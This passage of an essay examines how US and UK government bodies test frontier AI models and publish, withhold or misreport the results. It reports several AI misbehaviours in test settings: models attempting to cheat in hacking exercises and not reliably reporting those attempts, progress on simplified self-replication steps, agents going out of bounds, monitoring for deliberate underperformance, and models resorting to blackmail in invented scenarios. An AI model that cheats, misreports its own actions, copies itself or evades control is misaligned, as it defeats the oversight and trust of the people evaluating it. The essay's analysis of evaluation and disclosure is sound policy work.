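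CAISI doesn't seem to have published a separate assessment of any American model since the order. The pause can't fully explain this, because the pattern began earlier. The detailed joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, and CAISI's 2025 announcement about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic contained no test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency.

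Other public bodies have been more forthcoming. UK AISI published detailed results on OpenAI's models in September and December. GAO, which answers to Congress rather than the White House, published its covert test of four chatbots in November, though it did not say which chatbot gave which plan. The British government currently provides more information than CAISI about how well the newest American models can hack.

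CAISI hired a director in April who lasted only days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Fall's departure as a resignation, but Khanna, in his August letter to the Commerce Secretary, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. He also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and asked for the reasons by 1 September.

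ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, though the story gives no example of an altered finding. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

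### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. One possible reason is the risk of misuse, which was the concern reported at the time of CAISI's pause. A criminal could use a detailed report on models' hacking abilities to choose which model to use for which kind of attack. The argument for secrecy is strongest for working jailbreaks and unfixed flaws, where testers who favour openness also accept it. UK AISI withheld its own biology results in 2024.

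The case for withholding results is weaker for overall scores. Once a model is on sale, a criminal can test what it can do, but the hospital he plans to attack has no reason to do the same. After UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, the NCSC used the result to tell British organisations to patch their systems within hours. Defenders would have had less warning if the institute had not published the result.

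Developers also have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator with an unfiltered version could use it for a real cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge between them. These are mostly reasons to control what evaluators see and take away, since a table of scores would reveal few of these secrets. The same researchers suggest temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms at the company for reading sensitive documents.

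Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. A company that expects its answers to be publicized will probably volunteer less, and under a voluntary scheme it can decline to take part. The order's nondisclosure terms fit this reasoning, and the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. But the British experience suggests that developers can remain candid when some results are published. UK AISI published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and both developers have continued to work with it. It is less clear whether they would do so if every result became public.

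### The case for publication

People who agree on little else about AI object to the secrecy. Semafor reported that prominent organisations on the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework's release, warning of "a loss of public trust". Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be arbitrary. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't easily show that officials applied it unfairly.

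Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", a phrase that leaves room for security exceptions. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later, though nothing shows that the letter was the reason.

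Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Singapore's institute found the fault in its maths scoring only because two other institutes had run the same test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

The federation's proposed remedy is for government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. The agencies would still make the final decision, and nothing classified would be published. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time and staff, and the public would still have to trust a process it couldn't see, but a mistake like Singapore's would be more likely to be discovered.

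The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash-test results, could help someone attack a hospital. Face recognition is a closer precedent. NIST keeps its test photographs secret but explains its methods and publishes error rates for each named product. A government could likewise keep secret the tasks it uses to test models' hacking ability and publish the scores, or at least the rules for deciding which models to test.

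### How accurate reports can mislead as a set

Readers tend to judge AI systems in general from the reports they see. If someone chose which reports to release, that judgement can be badly wrong even though every report is accurate.

Suppose a government runs 100 tests, and 20 of them reveal a serious flaw. What the public sees depends on the rule for releasing results:

| What the government releases | Reports of a flaw | Reports of no flaw | Share of reports with a flaw |
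|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All the clean results and a quarter of the flaws | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| All the flaws and a quarter of the clean results | 20 | 20 | 50% |

In general, if a share *q* of tests finds a flaw, and the government releases a share *a* of those results and a share *b* of the clean ones, then

share of published reports with a flaw = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

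This equals the true share *q* only when *a* and *b* are the same. If a government used the middle rule for its own country's models and the bottom rule for a rival's, the rival's models would look more than eight times as likely to be flawed, even if the two groups were equally good.

There is no evidence that the American government follows such a rule. CAISI's reports are also partly protected against this problem, because CAISI runs American and Chinese models on the same tasks and a reader can compare them within a single report. But the reader can't see any flaw that CAISI found in an American model and described only to its developer.

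Leaving out a topic can mislead in the same way. CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models, unlike those of 2025, contain no results on propaganda. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, presents this as a halt to publishing, but CAISI may still be testing for propaganda. The 2026 reports don't show whether the newer models repeat propaganda, though someone who reads the reports in order might think the models have stopped.

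Developers can skew the record before any government does by submitting only the models they are confident about. The tests would then make models in general look safer than they are, even if the testers published honestly. Anthropic's refusal in September is not evidence that it had something to hide, but UK AISI cannot adjust its results for models it did not receive.

Readers could allow for much of this if they knew what was missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when a trial's results are never published. A testing body could keep a similar public list of the model, subject and date of each test, adding each entry once the model is on sale. If the list showed 40 tests and the body had published 10 reports, readers would at least know that 30 results were missing. The list would reveal no jailbreaks and few trade secrets, though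 a developer might object to the public learning that its model had been tested when the result stayed secret.

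## What a member of the public can learn from the reports

Even a complete public record would help only people who can understand it, and most government evaluations are written for officials, developers or security staff. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is meant for a wider audience. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, and had come to believe that the public needed accessible information about where AI was heading. The UK government also wanted the report to provide visible proof of Britain's commitment to responsible AI, according to its factsheet, and that aim gives ministers a motive to stress the good news.

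### What the Trends Report found

UK AISI drew on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The report concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025, and the institute usually ran each task ten times per model. These are some of the main results for the best models:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | About 50% solved |
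| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% better than the experts |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |

The institute also surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33 percent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year and that 4 percent did so daily.

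Someone with no technical background can learn from the reports that AI improved quickly in several unrelated subjects at once, and that no company had safeguards that experts couldn't get past. The comparisons with people help most. Few readers know what a good score on a hacking exercise is, but anyone can understand that a model has completed a task that usually requires ten years of experience.

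Some of the numbers are easy to misread because they are percentages of the experts' scores, not percentage points. The experts scored 38 percent on the biology questions, so "up to 60 percent better than the experts" means the best model scored about 61 percent (38 × 1.6). On troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the experts scored 44 percent, so "almost 90 percent better" means about 84 percent. The report includes the experts' scores, but readers have to do the multiplication themselves.

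The self-replication result is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers 11 of the institute's 20 tasks and each task is a simplified version of one step, such as passing an identity check to open a financial account. To spread across the internet, a model would have to get hold of its own files, obtain computing power, copy itself there and stay there. If it had an independent 60 percent chance at each stage, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The true chance was probably much lower, because models did worst at the later stages and would also have had to avoid detection. UK AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

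The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. When a companion chatbot went offline, hourly posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number. The increase shows little by itself, because a bank's customers would also complain if its app stopped working. Many of the posters described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal, which is better evidence that some people depend on these products, though it doesn't show how many.

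### Why the report can't help anyone choose a product

UK AISI left out the names of models and companies because it wanted to show trends, not compare products. A parent therefore won't learn from its report which chatbot is hardest to talk into giving dangerous advice, although the institute measured large differences.

The graphs can also be hard to interpret, because many of them have a line that tracks the best score so far. Suppose four models come out one after another and solve 20, 50, 35 and 30 percent of the tasks. The line rises from 20 to 50 and stays there, so a reader who follows it won't notice that the two newest models scored lower than the one before them. The best model in biology may also be different from the best model in hacking, so "the frontier" can be a combination of abilities from several companies' products that no single product has.

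Fear of annoying developers may have been another reason, but that explanation looks weaker now that the institute has criticised named models without losing access to new ones.

### A 2025 report in late 2026

The institute promised regular editions, but no second one seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its website was still promoting the first, including through a link at the top of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the article about the two models that had beaten its hardest cyber range. Readers who followed that link would have read that frontier models "still struggle to complete realistic, step-by-step cyber challenges", which was a fair summary in December 2025 but was out of date by April 2026.

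The estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI systems can complete doubles every eight months is also out of date, because the AI Security Institute has since reported faster growth. These corrections are in separate articles, so a casual reader would have to find them and work out which findings they replace. A dated note at the top of the old report would solve most of the problem.

### Five evaluations compared

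The table compares the Trends Report with four other evaluations: UK AISI's cheating study and its Zero Energy test, CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, and NIST's 2019 study of face recognition.

| Evaluation | Names the products? | Compares the AI with | States uncertainty in plain words? | Says what it leaves out? | Advice for readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report | No | Human experts, on many tests | Some, mostly in an appendix | Yes, effects in the real world | None |
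| Cheating study | Yes | Other models | Yes, the rates are minimums | Partly, cases the monitor missed | None for the public |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Other models | Yes, "a floor, not a ceiling" | Yes, live defenders | From the NCSC on the same day |
| DeepSeek | Yes | American models | Yes, the results are preliminary | Partly, it disclaims any general ranking | A warning from the Commerce Secretary |
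| Face recognition | Yes | Other software | Mostly in technical terms | Yes, the causes of the gaps | Owners should test their own systems |

None of the five reports gives lay readers everything they would want. The Trends Report has the best comparisons with humans, but it is the only one that doesn't name products. The Zero Energy results come closest to being useful, largely because a second agency turned them into advice.

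The lack of a human comparison matters less to a bank choosing face recognition software, which mainly needs to know which product makes the fewest mistakes, than to a reader who learns that AI models cheat in tests. That reader will want to know whether the models cheat more than people do, but nobody ran human hackers through the same exercises.

### "Every model cheated"

In July 2026, UK AISI wrote that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. An attempt can fail, as when a model searches the web for a published solution and finds none. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, left out the word "attempted", while The Decoder's, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, kept the distinction.

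Constantin also wrote that most of the models wouldn't admit they had done anything wrong, which makes them sound like liars. In UK AISI's own, milder account, the models didn't reliably report their attempts, but when they did acknowledge one, they often described it as allowed. This may have been an honest misunderstanding.

The news article, however, stated the rates of attempted cheating, which UK AISI had shown only in a graph. Over 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

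Without those rates, "every model" tells a reader very little. If a model tried to cheat in only 1 percent of its runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of catching it at least once in 475 runs would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 99%

The headline would very probably have been the same if all five models had cheated about a tenth as often. A better short version might be "Five AI models tried to break the rules in 8 to 14 percent of their hacking exercises", which is no longer than many headlines and includes the attempt, the frequency and the setting.

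### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". But the evaluation came with strong disclaimers, which were quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CAISI said that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known limitations, and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general".

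Lutnick drew a conclusion about two countries from a comparison of seven models. CAISI's disclaimer doesn't help lay readers much either. The agency's tests did find that American models were better at particular tasks, such as hacking, but CAISI seems to retract this with a blanket statement, so readers can't tell how much to believe.

MeriTalk printed both the boast and the disclaimers, but some of the numbers changed in the retelling:

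- It wrote that DeepSeek's newest model was 20 percent behind the best American one at solving tasks. That gap applied to software engineering and hacking, where it was largest.
- It attached the hijacking and jailbreaking results to the newest model, V3.1. CAISI had obtained them from an older one, R1-0528.
- It reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more than a comparable American model. CAISI had found that the American model cost 35 percent *less*. If DeepSeek charges a dollar for a job, the American model does it for 65 cents, which makes DeepSeek about 54 percent dearer.

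The last mistake makes DeepSeek look better, so bias is an unlikely explanation. A journalist in a hurry can easily get percentages the wrong way round, and CAISI could have prevented the mistake by giving both prices.

### Opposite headlines from one report

Summaries of the Trends Report contradicted each other. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the longer time needed to find a jailbreak as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. UK AISI had compared only two systems, on biological misuse alone, and had warned that progress elsewhere was much more limited.

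The press release also changed other details. The report referred to tasks that take a person *over* ten years of experience, but the release said *up to* ten years. The release said that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the tests, a broader claim than any in the report. UK AISI had found no evidence of models copying themselves or underperforming on purpose unless told to. It had checked for underperformance by running an automated monitor over about 2,700 records of past tests, and it accepted that the monitor could miss some cases. The release does state that the findings are not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk.

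Eight days later, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025) gave readers the opposite impression. The report's numbers can't settle whether safeguards are keeping up, because the time needed for a jailbreak and the length of hacking tasks measure different things. Taken literally, the numbers would favour the government, since jailbreak time rose 40-fold in six months, while task length, which doubles every eight months, grows only 1.7-fold in that time.

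*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, has a headline that suggests something UK AISI had looked for and not found. The article's opening sentence does mention that models underperformed when prompted to do so.

Researchers don't always accept the blame for such misreadings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Evan Hubinger, who worked on an Anthropic study of AI models that resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. He argued that the researchers had put the test's artificial nature "front-and-centre". That defence is fair when a journalist ignores a prominent warning, but it works less well for UK AISI's cheating study, where the most important numbers were missing from the text.

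### How far the findings travel

News of the tests reaches people outside the field. The trade association techUK published *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) for technology companies on the day the report came out. News of the Zero Energy results spread much further. The Pakistani broadcaster Geo News carried the AFP news agency's story the next day as *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

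Moon (2026) covered the July incident under the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, though OpenAI's model accounted for only one of the ten runs in which an agent went out of bounds. The AI Security Institute had pointed out that its test conditions didn't reflect how the public accesses these models.

Parliament uses the reports too. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, quoted the Trends Report's finding that some abilities relevant to evading human control were improving, alongside the view of experts that current systems can't undermine human control. A peer also cited the report in a debate on superintelligent AI, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief.

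Ministers have sometimes said that tests took place without giving the results. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra answers a question about AI law by saying that the institute had tested more than 30 models. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister tells the Lords that the institute had access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Both statements are reassuring, but a voter can't tell from them whether the models did well or badly.

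Much less is known about what ordinary people understand from the reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents about uses of AI. The survey found that 93 percent had heard of driverless cars, but it did not ask about the bodies that test AI. No published survey seems to show how many people have heard of UK AISI, and there is little evidence that anyone has checked whether lay readers understand its reports.

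The institute, which recruited nearly 77,000 people for its persuasion experiments, is well placed to test how the wording of a result affects what readers understand. It could show some volunteers the phrase "60 percent better than experts" and others the two scores, 61 percent for the model and 38 percent for experts, and then ask both groups how many questions the model got right.

### Whether guidance is enough

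It may not matter much if the public never reads these reports. Most patients rely on doctors to read drug trials for them. The AI Security Institute similarly says it informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that existing regulators would use the institute's findings.

This worked well for Zero Energy. In its response, the NCSC advised all organisations to reassess their defences, and Constantin passed on that advice. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre, offers simple steps, such as having a tested plan for responding to an attack. Those steps are more useful to the manager of a dental practice than the news that a model solved a cyber range in 12 out of 12 attempts.

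But this arrangement requires an agency that turns results into advice, and computer security is unusual in having one. People decide for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot or ask it about an election. The Trends Report has findings on both subjects but doesn't advise readers on what to do.

Specialists may also fail to act on what they know. British police, for instance, lobbied to keep using biased face recognition software. Voters need some of the evidence to judge how well officials handle such problems. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in the previous survey.

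Guidance is better for technical risks that an organisation has to manage, and publishing results directly is better where people make the choice themselves. Direct publication needn't involve anything secret. UK AISI's persuasion study, for example, named GPT-4o as a model that became less accurate when told to argue with facts and evidence. Anyone who discusses politics with a chatbot can act on that finding by checking what the chatbot tells them. Running the same test on the chatbots of late 2026 would be more useful to them than another graph of what the most advanced models can do.
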